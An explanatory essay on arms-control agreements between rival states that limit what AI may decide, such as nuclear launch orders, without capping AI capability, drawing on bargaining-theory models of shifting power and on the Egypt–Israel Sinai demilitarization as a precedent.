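# Separating control from capability in AI restraint agreements between rivals

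## What does it mean to limit what AI controls but not how capable it becomes?

Rival states that negotiate over artificial intelligence (AI) tend to want to keep developing the technology, for their economies as much as for their armed forces. They also tend to want assurance that the other side's AI systems will not make certain decisions on their own; the usual example is the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. These aims conflict because a state that improves its AI also improves the systems to which it could one day hand those decisions, and its rival has little more than a promise that it will not. A halt to development would give firmer assurance, but both sides would have to give up the technology they are competing for.

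One option is to restrict which decisions AI can make while leaving its development alone. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this distinction in November 2026, saying that a Trump-Xi understanding on human involvement in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition" over AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Whether rivals could keep to such a limit depends first on exactly what the agreement would restrict.

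### Capability limits and use limits

A capability limit restricts how capable AI systems may become, or the computing power and training used to make them more capable. A use limit restricts what AI may do or decide, however capable it is. The narrowest use limits are domain exclusions, which bar AI from acting autonomously in one named function, such as ordering a nuclear launch.

Limits on how a technology is used are older than AI. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point to the international ban on blinding lasers, which forbids the use of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness but doesn't limit a laser's power. They also note that the European powers' treaties on submarines, aircraft and poison gas, signed between 1868 and 1936, did not restrict the underlying chemistry and engineering. These rules have a mixed record. The laser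 ban has held so far, though Lamberth and Scharre also argue that arms control works most often on weapons that are not especially valuable, and many armed forces regard AI as especially valuable. The early rule on gas failed partly because it outlawed gas only in projectiles, which technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at the Second Battle of Ypres.

An air force could use the same large language model, an AI that produces text and can also operate other software, for three tasks that give it different amounts of control. In an intelligence office, the model condenses intercepted messages and satellite reports into a two-page summary. In an operations center, it ranks possible targets and recommends which to strike. Linked to a drone, it picks a target and releases the weapon with no further step by an operator. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it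 learned in training, are identical in all three places, but its output goes to a reader in the first, a commander in the second and a release mechanism in the third.

A capability limit treats the three tasks the same way. If a model is more capable than the limit allows, the air force may not have it, even for writing summaries. If the model is less capable, the limit doesn't stop the air force from using it for the drone. A use limit can treat the tasks differently. A ban on weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention would rule out only the drone task. It would permit target recommendation because a person still approves each strike, but a commander with a few seconds to decide may add very little to the machine's ranking.

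### Four points at which an agreement can apply

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) sorts arms control by the stage of a weapon's life it affects: access to the underlying technology, development and production, the quantity a state may hold, and use in war. Limits on quantity mean little for software, because anyone with a copy can duplicate it. For AI, it is more useful to sort rules by whether they apply to the inputs to training, the capability of the finished model, the places where a state deploys it, or the decisions it may make without a person.

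**Inputs to training** are computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms and skilled people. Compute gets the most attention because AI chips are physical objects made in a few factories. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which states ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centers and track new chips as factories make them. Existing models would keep running, and the threshold alone would not restrict their military use.

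A compute cap also leaves developers free to improve their data and algorithms, unless the agreement covers research as well. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that for this reason even a cap below the level that developers now commonly use would not pause AI development. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end of that range, a cap left unchanged for three years would by then allow models whose capability would have required 27 times as much compute at the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes restrictions on research as well as chips.

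A rule on the **capability of the finished model** would forbid any system with a named ability, such as designing biological weapons or automating AI research. States could train models however they liked and use any that passed the test. Developers might comply by making a model deliberately weak at particular tasks. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give the example of OpenAI, which filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. They also caution against expecting tests before release to catch everything a general-purpose model can do.

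The larger difficulty is that such a rule takes effect late. Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 specialized chips to train but only a few to run. Judging by the top openly released models, its weights take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a forbidden model exists, a state that has deleted every copy may be unable to prove it.

A deployment limit keeps AI out of a named place, network or type of equipment. States have already agreed to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed and military bases out of Antarctica. A similar agreement might keep AI systems out of missile launch centers, or autonomous patrol boats out of a disputed strait. A state under such a rule could still build the most capable model in the world and run it everywhere else with as much autonomy as it liked. Lamberth and Scharre suggest a ban on all small armed drones,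 whether or not AI guides them, which would be cruder but easier for outsiders to check.

The lightest rule allows AI in the launch center but requires a person to give the order. Software may read the sensors, compare the options and draft the order. The US military describes its practice in similar terms. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human "in the loop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Such a rule leaves much of what AI can do unrestricted, including nearly everything that shapes what the person sees before deciding.

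Rules on inputs and finished models are capability limits, while rules on deployment and unattended decisions are use limits. They apply to the air force's model as follows.

| Rule | Summarizing intelligence | Recommending targets | Releasing a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training above a compute cap | Allowed if training stayed under the cap | Same | Same |
| No model with a named dangerous ability | Allowed if the model lacks the ability | Same | Same |
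| No AI in nuclear launch centers | Allowed elsewhere | Allowed elsewhere | Allowed elsewhere |
| No weapon release without a person's order | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that arms control proposals for military AI often focus on specific, well-defined targets, because broad bans are hard to achieve and software is hard to verify.

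### Two meanings of "control"

In "arms control" and "export control", "control" concerns which states may possess a technology and on what terms. In "human control", it concerns who has authority over a machine's decisions. Either kind can exist without the other. A state might guard a model so well that no rival ever obtains a copy, and then let it fire missiles unsupervised. Another might rent a model from a foreign company, with no say over how the company builds it, and still have an officer make every decision. A limit on what AI controls concerns human authority and can leave possession unchanged.

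The military meaning of "control" complicates this further. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy run an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese security experts. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the American participants distinguish command, the authority to tell someone what to do, from control, the act of telling them. By these definitions, a system can exercise control on a commander's behalf without having any authority of its own. A promise that AI will not "control" nuclear weapons could then mean that no machine may originate a launch order, or that no machine may even pass one along. The second promise would be much broader because it would cover much of the communications network.

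The experts in the dialogue saw the risk that the two sides would use the same words to mean different things. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that, for their first six terms, the two teams set each government's published definitions side by side instead of trying to write shared ones. This helps negotiators see where they differ, but two governments could still sign the same sentence and interpret its obligations differently.

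### Nuclear command, control and communications

A nuclear domain exclusion would apply to some part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders. The Congressional Research Service reports one estimate that American NC3 comprises about 250 separate systems, including warning satellites, radars and airborne command posts.

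*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions the Pentagon assigns to NC3: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces, and managing them day to day. It also describes the "always/never" requirement that a launch ordered by the president must always be possible, and a launch without presidential authority, or by accident, must never happen. AI that sorts warning data faster might help a valid order go out in time, while AI able to act on a false alarm would raise the risk of an unauthorized or accidental launch.

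An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) altogether would cover radar processing and maintenance planning, while an agreement about launch orders would cover only the decision and the steps that carry it out. The boundary of NC3 is also not fixed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a US strategy for joining up military command systems, in which AI helps commanders make sense of incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. The more closely NC3 connects to the other command systems, the harder it becomes to say where a nuclear exclusion would begin.

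### Limits and confidence-building

Capability limits and use limits are both forms of arms control, which covers agreements that restrict weapons at any stage from research to use in war. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that makes misunderstanding less likely without restricting forces. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish the two by method, with confidence-building relying on transparency and cooperation and traditional arms control on agreed limits and reductions.

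Lamberth and Scharre conclude that an agreement's legal status seems to have little effect on its success, and that states comply mainly because they fear a rival would respond to a violation in kind. An unwritten understanding that no machine may order a launch could therefore count as arms control if both governments treated it as a limit, while a signed treaty that only set up a hotline would still be a confidence-building measure.

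### What land and missiles can and cannot teach

Older agreements have separated owning something from using it for military ends. A demilitarized zone is territory where an agreement forbids certain military forces or activities, whoever owns the land. A buffer zone is an area between opposing forces that both agree to keep clear, often with a third party on patrol. Restricted deployment lets a state possess or develop a weapon but limits where, how or in what numbers the state may field it.

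All three arrangements are relevant to AI because they let a state keep what it valued while giving up part of what its neighbor feared. Egypt can own Sinai, farm it, drill for oil and collect taxes there, but it agreed to keep its tanks out of much of the peninsula. A state can also own a missile and agree not to station it within range of a rival. Under a similar limit on AI use, a state would keep its models, data centers and research but would not let AI control one particular decision.

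The comparison is weakest where it depends on physical things. Land stays in place where satellites and patrols can watch it, whereas AI is digital and private companies drive much of its development. Fujimoto and Benz add that the state of the art can advance while diplomats are still negotiating. Hatz argues that historical comparison is still worthwhile despite such differences, since it is useful to learn that an old method would fail for AI. Old methods of checking compliance may well fail in this way. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a weapon with advanced software can look just like one without it, that a state could update the software after inspectors leave, and that a rival probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command at all. Satellites can see an armored division drive back into a forbidden zone, but a model in a building that no foreign inspector has entered might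 need just new software permissions to go from advising a launch crew to issuing orders.

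## When can rivals split a disputed good from the power it brings?

A state can easily reverse such a use limit, so the limit is worth something to its rival only if the state will still want to keep it once its AI has improved. Political scientists who treat war as a failure of bargaining have studied such promises since the 1990s. Their models mostly concern territory and armies, but they address the same problem of separating a good from its military value.

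### Trading across issues

Suppose two states disagree about two rules. State A leads in AI and wants no limits on development, while State B is behind and wants a cap on training. On nuclear weapons, B wants a strict domain exclusion that keeps AI out of every step leading to a launch. A wants a looser rule that gives its planners more options. The table uses invented values for how much each state cares about getting its way.

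| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets its way on freedom to develop | 8 | 3 |
| Gets its way on nuclear launch | 2 | 7 |
| They split each issue in half | 5 | 5 |
| A gets its way on development, B on nuclear launch | 8 | 7 |

If the two states compromise halfway on each issue, they might agree to a loose cap on training and an exclusion that covers only some of the steps to a launch. Both do better if each concedes the issue it cares less about.

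The gain comes entirely from the states' different priorities. If B also valued development at 8 and the launch rule at 2, the same trade would leave B with only 2, and no other exchange could make both states better off than an even split. A trade is unnecessary where the states want the same thing. If both would prefer that neither automate its launch decisions, because a false alarm on either side could kill people in both countries, they can agree to that without conceding anything on development.

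The issues must also be separable, meaning that A's use of its freedom to develop must not undo what B received in return. If the exclusion would become worthless to B once A's progress let A get around it, B gains from the trade only if it thinks the exclusion has at least a 71 percent chance of lasting. Below that, the expected value of B's 7 points is less than the 5 it would get from an even split.

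Negotiators can also change which issues they bargain over. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, used various international cases to show that adding or removing an issue can create room for an agreement, but can also shrink or destroy it. For example, if B refused to sign a launch exclusion until A lifted its export controls on chips, the two might lose a deal they could have reached on the launch rule alone.

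### The commitment problem

B doubts that the exclusion will last mainly because it is unsure what A will do once A is stronger. This is a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a deal after it has grown stronger. No court can force a great power to keep its promise the way a court can enforce a contract between two companies.

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) models the problem over two periods. A rising state and a declining state share a territory. In each period the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war holds all the territory from then on, and both sides suffer a one-time loss from fighting. The model assumes complete information, so each state knows the other's strength, preferences and losses from fighting, as well as how the balance of power will change.

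Let p(1) and p(2) be the rising state's chance of winning a war in each period. Let d be the declining state's discount factor, which measures how much it cares about the future: at 0.9, a gain next period is worth 90 percent of the same gain now. Let c be its cost of war, measured against the value of holding all the territory for one period. If states value land in proportion to its size, bargaining fails when

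p(2) > [(1 + d)/d] × p(1) + [(1 − d)/d] × c

With d = 0.9, p(1) = 0.3 and c = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.64. The declining state therefore fights now if the rising state's chance of winning will grow to 0.8, but not if something limits that chance to 0.6.

If the declining state fights at once, it has a 70 percent chance of winning territory worth 1 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. Its expected gain is 1.33, or 1.23 after the cost of war. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most all the territory in the first period, and will offer just enough in the second to prevent a war. If the rising state's odds of winning are 0.8 by then, it will offer 10 percent of the territory, which brings the declining state's total to at most 1.09. If its odds are 0.6, it will offer 30 percent, which brings the total up to 1.27 and makes waiting better than fighting.

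Both states could do better than the war at 0.8. If the declining state kept all the territory in the first period and 28 percent in the second, it would get about 1.25. The rising state would get about 0.65, compared with at most 0.57 from war. But when the second period arrived, the rising state would have no reason to give up 28 percent, because the declining state would accept 10 percent.

Patience affects the threshold much more than the cost of war does. With d at 0.5, the threshold rises to 1, so no increase in the rival's strength would start a war. Tripling the cost of war to 0.3 moves the threshold only to about 0.67, because a state that finds war more costly will also have to accept a worse offer later. The effect is this small because the rising state makes the offers. If the declining state makes them instead, it keeps what the two save by not fighting, and a costlier war does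 much more to preserve peace.

### Bargaining over power itself

The states in this model can bargain only over land, while real governments also negotiate over weapons and where to put them. Chadefaux therefore adds a second good, military resources, which determine the odds of winning a war in the next period but are otherwise worthless to their owner. When offers can cover both land and military resources, the states never go to war in equilibrium, however large or fast the shift in power would have been.

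The same numbers illustrate the proof. The rising state can propose to take 30 percent of the territory, which matches its current odds, and leave the balance of military resources unchanged. The declining state would get 70 percent of the territory now and 60 percent later, worth 1.24 in total, slightly more than the 1.23 it expects from war. The rising state would get 0.66, also more than it could get by fighting. The declining state doesn't have to trust the rising state's intentions, because the rising state won't be strong enough to demand more.

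A state can make this kind of concession without destroying anything. Chadefaux counts distance from a border as part of an army's capability, so a state gives up some power when it moves its troops back, even if its army stays the same size. Demilitarized zones such as the Rhineland and Sinai apply this idea to territory, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 applied a similar one to battleships. But a concession has to be hard to reverse. On July 30, 1914, the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered French troops to withdraw ten kilometers along the whole German border, but General Joffre later reversed the order.

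The European Coal and Steel Community is a closer comparison for AI because coal and steel were civilian goods that a state also needed for war. The treaty that created it in 1951 put French and German production under a common High Authority, which could monitor and fine companies. The authority could not physically enforce its rules, but as Chadefaux points out, monitoring would give early warning of a violation, and a state that kept violating such precise rules would reveal hostile intentions. Germany's economy could meanwhile keep growing, whereas the Treaty of Versailles had tried to hold it back. The case is weaker evidence for rivals of equal strength, since West Germany had recently lost a war and was still under occupation when the talks began. The Community was also a trade arrangement that its members wanted for economic reasons.

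These cases show that states bargain over power, but not how often this prevents war. Chadefaux argues that such bargaining is more common than the visible cases suggest, because states often hold back quietly when they expect a rival to object. In the 18th century, for instance, the French minister Choiseul chose to keep the navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because a quiet period could also mean that neither state was considering war.

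### When the good is itself a source of power

The peaceful result requires the two goods to be separate, so that land adds nothing to a state's strength and weapons add nothing to its welfare. In practice, more land can mean more factories and recruits. Fungibility is the ease with which something valued for its own sake can be turned into military power. Money is highly fungible, and AI seems to be too, since a model that helps a company write software can also help an armed force find weaknesses in an enemy's software.

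To study the hardest case, Chadefaux removes the separate military resources and lets each state's current share of territory determine its odds of winning a later war. A state can then reduce its power only by giving up territory it wants to keep. War becomes possible again if the two states differ in how much they value the future, and the danger is greatest when the rising state is the less patient one.

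Suppose a declining state holds 80 percent of the territory and would win a war 60 percent of the time. Each side would lose the equivalent of 5 percent of the territory's value by fighting. If the declining state kept 74 percent of the territory, its chance of winning a war next period would fall to 40 percent, and if it kept 65 percent, its chance would fall to 10 percent. A patient rising state would accept 26 percent now, because its new strength will bring it more later. A rising state that cared only about the present would insist on at least 35 percent, which is what it could expect from war. A declining state that cares about the future would fight rather than concede that much, because conceding would leave it with only a 10 percent chance of winning a later war.

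Chadefaux suggests that autocracies may be more patient than democracies, which would make a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. But discount rates are hard to observe, and the article does not test the idea. Drawing conclusions about the United States and China from it would be unwise, especially since each could see itself as losing ground in some part of AI.

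War is less likely when the states are equally patient. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies two states that repeatedly divide territory, with each division setting their odds of winning a war in the next round. If those odds change smoothly with the amount of land each state holds, there is no war. The state with the advantage makes a series of demands, each too small to be worth fighting over, a pattern known as "salami tactics".

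Each slice can be very thin. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, its discount factor is 0.9, and its loss from a war would equal the value of one period's use of all the land, Fearon's formula implies that it gives up 1 percent of the territory per round. A state that began with half would disappear after 50 rounds, and at no point would it have been better off resisting.

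Whether the concessions stop depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning. Fearon finds that if extra land adds little to a state's chances, the two sides settle near an equal division. If it adds a lot, a state that starts with a clear lead ends up with nearly everything.

War can return when a small transfer of territory would cause a large jump in power. Fearon gives the example of two states separated by a river, where controlling land on the far bank would let either one conquer the other quickly. The Golan Heights, high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967, are a real example of land whose loss could cause such a jump. No concession is small in these cases, because even a thin strip of land changes the odds a great deal. The state that would have to give it up may prefer to fight while it still can. But a jump leads to war only if one of the states is also dissatisfied,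 meaning that it expects more from war than from the current division.

In Fearon's model, even a tiny jump can lead to war if the states are patient enough. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces this to the cost of fighting, which in the model becomes negligible next to the future benefits that very patient states expect. If war instead destroys a fixed share of everything in dispute, a small jump need not cause a war, at least when the state making the concession also sets the terms. If war destroys 20 percent, for example, the odds of winning would have to change by more than 25 percentage points for war to result.

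### First-strike advantages

States can face the same difficulty even when neither is growing. Powell considers two states that are each more likely to win if they attack first. A state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first, so negotiating shifts power to the rival.

Suppose a state would win 65 percent of the time if it struck first and 35 percent if it were struck first. Waiting could lower its chance of winning by 30 points. If war would destroy 20 percent of the territory the two states are fighting over, no division of it would make both prefer peace to striking first. Powell derives the limit on this first-strike advantage as the share that war would destroy divided by the share that would survive, here 0.2/0.8, or 25 points. For patient states, the same limit applies to a rival's growth between one round and the next. In general, bargaining fails when power shifts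 by more than the states would save by not fighting.

First-strike advantages are the most promising case for limits that don't reduce capability. These advantages depend heavily on where forces are and how quickly they can act, and a state can change both without giving up any weapons. If two armies each pull back 50 kilometers, both keep their strength, but neither would gain as much from a surprise attack.

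### When could a use limit on AI be enough?

The models of Chadefaux, Fearon and Powell suggest that limiting how AI is used helps to the extent that the danger depends on deploying it rather than possessing it. This is an inference, because none of the three was writing about AI.

In the earlier example, the rising state's chance of winning was going to grow from 0.3 to 0.8, and the declining state would fight if that chance passed 0.64. Suppose AI causes the whole increase. If 0.2 of it would come from letting AI control weapons without human approval, a ban on such control would hold the chance to 0.6, and the declining state could accept the remaining increase. If only 0.1 would come from such control, the chance would still reach 0.7, and the ban would fail to prevent the war even if the rising state fully obeyed it.

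A rule that keeps AI out of nuclear launch orders fits the first part of this test well. A capable model in a laboratory cannot launch a missile by mistake until someone connects it to the launch system, and a state can keep it disconnected without losing the model's economic value. But because the state keeps the model, the rule may do little about the balance of power. A government that fears its rival will use AI to track its submarines or break into its military networks would have as much to fear after signing. The rule can make an accidental launch less likely without reducing the wider commitment problem.

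Some of the dangers governments fear would come with possessing advanced AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure other countries if it alone had AI that outperformed people at most or all cognitive tasks. It might use such AI to design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Some writers expect this to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could prevail in any contest indefinitely. Patell and Guest regard this as far from certain, but argue that rivals who came to believe it might attack preventively.

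A promise not to use that power against other states would be a very broad use limit, and Patell and Guest identify two problems with it. First, the power shift could make today's penalties look trivial. A damaged reputation matters less to a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage. Second, intentions change. A sincere president will eventually leave office, and even the same officials may want different things once they can have them. Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise would be hard to make if everyone were certain the United States alone would gain such power.

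They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make it difficult or impossible for a state to threaten another's survival. In the terms of Chadefaux's model, a state that takes such an action gives up some power instead of promising not to use it. A limit on AI use would come closer to this if reversing it took months of visible work, such as rebuilding a launch network, than if it took an update that no outsider could see.

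*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an essay about competition to build superintelligence, argues that the race itself could lead a state that is behind to strike preemptively. If that is right, a limit on deployment would come too late. The essay cites a war game in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But according to the explanation it quotes, other states could see deployment as a threat to their existence if no earlier treaty protected their autonomy. An agreement on use might therefore still work if the states that are behind trusted it. A war game is also limited evidence of what governments would do.

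In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level or above, will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In Fearon's terms, states expect power to jump. If AI instead adds to military strength gradually, rivals have more opportunities to adjust a use limit before either gets too far ahead. An agreement to limit use therefore depends more on how quickly permitted AI can be converted into military power than on how capable the AI is.

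Rivals may also treat civilian AI as more interchangeable with state power than it is. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. These military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. If rivals can see a game-playing program this way, they will have a lot to worry about under an agreement that leaves companies free to develop AI.

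### How well do the assumptions fit?

Complete information is the assumption furthest from real negotiations over AI. Powell defends it as a way to isolate the commitment problem, since states that know everything about each other can still fight over what one of them will do later. British leaders, for example, became more willing to fight in 1939 as they became more certain about Hitler's aims, which is hard to explain if uncertainty caused the war.

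A use limit, though, may fail even if the rival is keeping it, because the other state can't be sure of that. In the numerical example, the declining state accepts an agreement that holds its rival's odds to 0.6. Suppose it can't tell until the second period whether the rival has secretly broken the agreement, which would raise those odds to 0.8. It would then prefer war if it thought the chance of cheating was above about 22 percent.

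Uncertainty can also make peace easier. If the declining state thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will raise its rival's odds to 0.8 and a 50 percent chance that they will stay at 0.3, it expects average odds of 0.55 and doesn't fight. Patell and Guest similarly argue that other governments may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one against them. These governments may also expect to catch up. Under these conditions a modest reassurance could be enough, and it might need to last only until the balance changed.

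The two-state models also leave out third parties. Chadefaux shows in a separate model that a state may refuse to weaken itself for one rival because it would then be weaker against another. For instance, the United States could hesitate to accept a limit with China that did not bind Russia. Domestic politics can also hinder an agreement. In 1930 Prime Minister Hamaguchi of Japan signed a naval agreement that the army and many right-wing politicians saw as a betrayal, and someone tried to assassinate him the same year.

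States may also be unable to hand over the relevant kind of power. Chadefaux accepts that they can't transfer knowledge or experience, but replies that these mostly make material forces more valuable and rarely win wars alone. For AI, this argument favors limits on chips and data centers over limits on use, which leave both in place.

A use limit would also do nothing about the cost of competition, because both sides would still be free to develop AI and would keep paying for the race. Powell shows that a state may prefer war even when power isn't shifting, if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried in a letter that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship.

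The evidence that power shifts cause wars in this way is also limited. Powell acknowledges in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that the shift has to be very large, and that states can often offset a shift by spending more on their armed forces. The strongest statistical support comes from American state politics, where a party that expects to lose power makes its policies harder to change. A party can lose control of a legislature by losing a few seats, but the balance of power between countries rarely changes so abruptly. Powell leaves open how important the mechanism will prove.

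For nuclear-armed rivals, the destruction a war would cause may be the biggest difference. By Powell's formula, if war would destroy half of everything in dispute, no shift in the odds could make fighting worthwhile, and a nuclear war could destroy far more than half. Patell and Guest warn that a government might still risk war if it thought its country's survival was at stake. But a state that fears its rival's AI could also respond without going to war, by sabotaging a data center or deploying its own AI before it was ready. Patell and Guest mention reckless deployment as a possible reaction. It would especially damage a limit on AI use, because a government trying to catch up has the most to gain from handing decisions to machines.

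## Why did some demilitarized and buffer zones hold while others collapsed?

Some demilitarized zones have lasted for decades, even though a state that keeps its army out of one could usually send it back within hours. A promise to keep AI out of launch decisions would be just as easy to reverse. *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (2026), a brief from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes the purpose of these zones as separating armed forces to make deliberate and accidental incidents less likely. When zones collapsed, the other side usually knew at once, but nobody was both willing and able to respond.

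### How Egypt recovered Sinai without bringing its army to the border

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967 and still held most of it after the 1973 war. Egypt wanted all of it back, while Israel didn't want Egyptian tanks on its border. Dividing the peninsula would have satisfied neither. Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981) made the settlement a textbook example of negotiation. The two governments' positions on who should hold the land were incompatible, but their interests were not, because Egypt cared most about sovereignty and Israel about security.

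The *Peace Treaty Between Israel and Egypt* (1979) restored Egypt's full sovereignty over the Sinai Peninsula and limited both states' forces in four zones.

| Zone | Location | Forces allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, next to the Suez Canal | One Egyptian mechanized division, with up to 22,000 personnel, 230 tanks and 126 artillery pieces |
| B | Central Sinai | Four Egyptian border battalions, with up to 4,000 personnel, light weapons and wheeled vehicles |
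| C | Eastern Sinai, along the border and the Gulf of Aqaba | Egyptian civil police with light weapons, and an international force |
| D | A strip of Israel along the border | Four Israeli infantry battalions, with up to 4,000 personnel and 180 armored vehicles, but no tanks or artillery |

These limits protect Israel mainly through distance. Egypt may keep any number of tanks west of the canal, but in Sinai they must stay in Zone A, which in the north is separated from Israel by more than 100 kilometers of desert. An Egyptian armored force would have to cross that desert in the open while Israel called up its reserves. In Sinai, Egyptian combat aircraft may fly only over Zone A, and only civilian airfields are allowed in any of the treaty's zones. The treaty therefore reduces the advantage of striking first without making either army smaller.

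The annex also bars from the zones any forces, weapons or fortifications that it doesn't specifically permit, so Egypt can't introduce a new type of weapon on the grounds that nobody thought to ban it in 1979. A list of forbidden items would have become outdated sooner, and an AI agreement that tried to name every prohibited use would probably have the same problem.

The limits cover all of Sinai, about 60,000 square kilometers, but only a narrow strip of Israel, called Zone D. Egypt accepted this imbalance because it was getting back land it had failed to recover by force. Zone D did little for Egypt's security, but it let President Anwar Sadat say that both countries had accepted restrictions.

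Israel withdrew from the Sinai in two stages, the first within nine months of ratification and the second within three years. International troops entered each area as the Israelis left, and Egyptian units followed within a week. Egypt and Israel were to establish normal relations after the first stage, so Israel could see whether Egypt was complying before giving up the eastern part of the peninsula. The two states had already tried this method on a smaller scale under agreements of 1974 and 1975, when they separated their armies with a UN buffer zone and American civilians ran warning stations near two mountain passes.

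Egypt's ties to other Arab states were another difficulty, since a war between Israel and Syria could have drawn Egypt in. Egypt and Israel both promised to carry out the treaty regardless of what other states did, and to take on no obligation that conflicted with it. These promises partly addressed the third-party problem in the bargaining models, where a state hesitates to weaken itself in a deal with one rival because it also faces another.

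### Monitoring and American backing

The treaty between Egypt and Israel provides for inspections at least twice a month, and for an extra one within 48 hours if either side asks. Officers from the inspected country accompany the inspectors, who report their findings to both governments. The two countries also agreed to open liaison offices in El-Arish and Beersheba with a direct telephone line between them, partly to keep errors and misreadings from escalating.

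Egypt and Israel expected the United Nations to inspect the zones, but the Soviet Union opposed the treaty and the Security Council never authorized a force. In letters accompanying the treaty, President Jimmy Carter had promised that the United States would arrange a substitute if the UN did not act. This led to the Multinational Force and Observers (MFO), an independent organization that began work in 1982. Egypt, Israel and the United States pay for most of it. The MFO has only a little over 1,000 soldiers, far too few to stop an invasion. It is useful because it gives both governments the same account of what is in the zones, from a source other than their rival.

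Carter also wrote that if either side violated the treaty or threatened to, the United States would consult them and take whatever action it considered appropriate. This wording committed the United States to very little, and American aid has probably mattered more. Egypt has received around $1.3 billion in military aid in most years since the 1980s, and would put that money at risk by breaking the treaty openly. Aid differs from a promise to fight because it gives Egypt a continuing reason to comply, and the United States can withdraw it with little harm to itself.

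Patell and Guest's worry that a sincere leader will eventually leave office applied to Egypt as much as to any country. Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, while Israel was still withdrawing, but Israel completed the withdrawal. The limits then survived the fall of Hosni Mubarak in 2011 and a year of government by Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, a movement that had long opposed the treaty. Each new Egyptian government inherited the peninsula and the aid, and faced the prospect of a damaging war if it abandoned the limits.

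### The UN force that left in 1967

Egypt could end an earlier peacekeeping arrangement in Sinai on its own. After Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, the UN sent its Emergency Force to supervise the ceasefire and patrol the frontier. Israel refused to host the force, so it operated only on the Egyptian side, where it needed Egypt's consent. No treaty with Israel limited Egypt's army in the peninsula.

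In May 1967 President Gamal Abdel Nasser moved troops into Sinai and asked the UN force to leave. Secretary-General U Thant agreed on May 18, reasoning that the force could not stay without Egypt's permission. India and Yugoslavia, which supplied many of the soldiers, were ready to take them home in any case. Four days later Nasser announced the closure of the Strait of Tiran, Israel's route to the Red Sea, and on June 5 Israel attacked.

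The UN's departure was only one cause of the war. A few thousand lightly armed soldiers could not have held back either army, and Nasser might have closed the strait with them still in the country. But their presence gave him an excuse not to confront Israel. Once they left, rival Arab governments could no longer mock him for hiding behind the UN, and it became harder for him to back down.

Outside assurances also proved weak. Israel had withdrawn from Sinai in 1957 partly because the United States supported Israel's right to use the Straits of Tiran. In 1967 the United States tried to assemble an international fleet to reopen the straits, but few countries would join.

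To prevent a repeat of 1967, the 1979 treaty barred Egypt and Israel from asking the UN force to leave. Unless both agreed otherwise, the UN could remove the force only with Security Council approval, including the votes of all five permanent members. The rule was never tested on a UN force in Sinai, because the MFO took over the job. It still shows that, after 1967, both governments preferred consent given once, for a long period, to consent that a state can withdraw in the middle of a crisis.

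### Changing Sinai's limits by agreement

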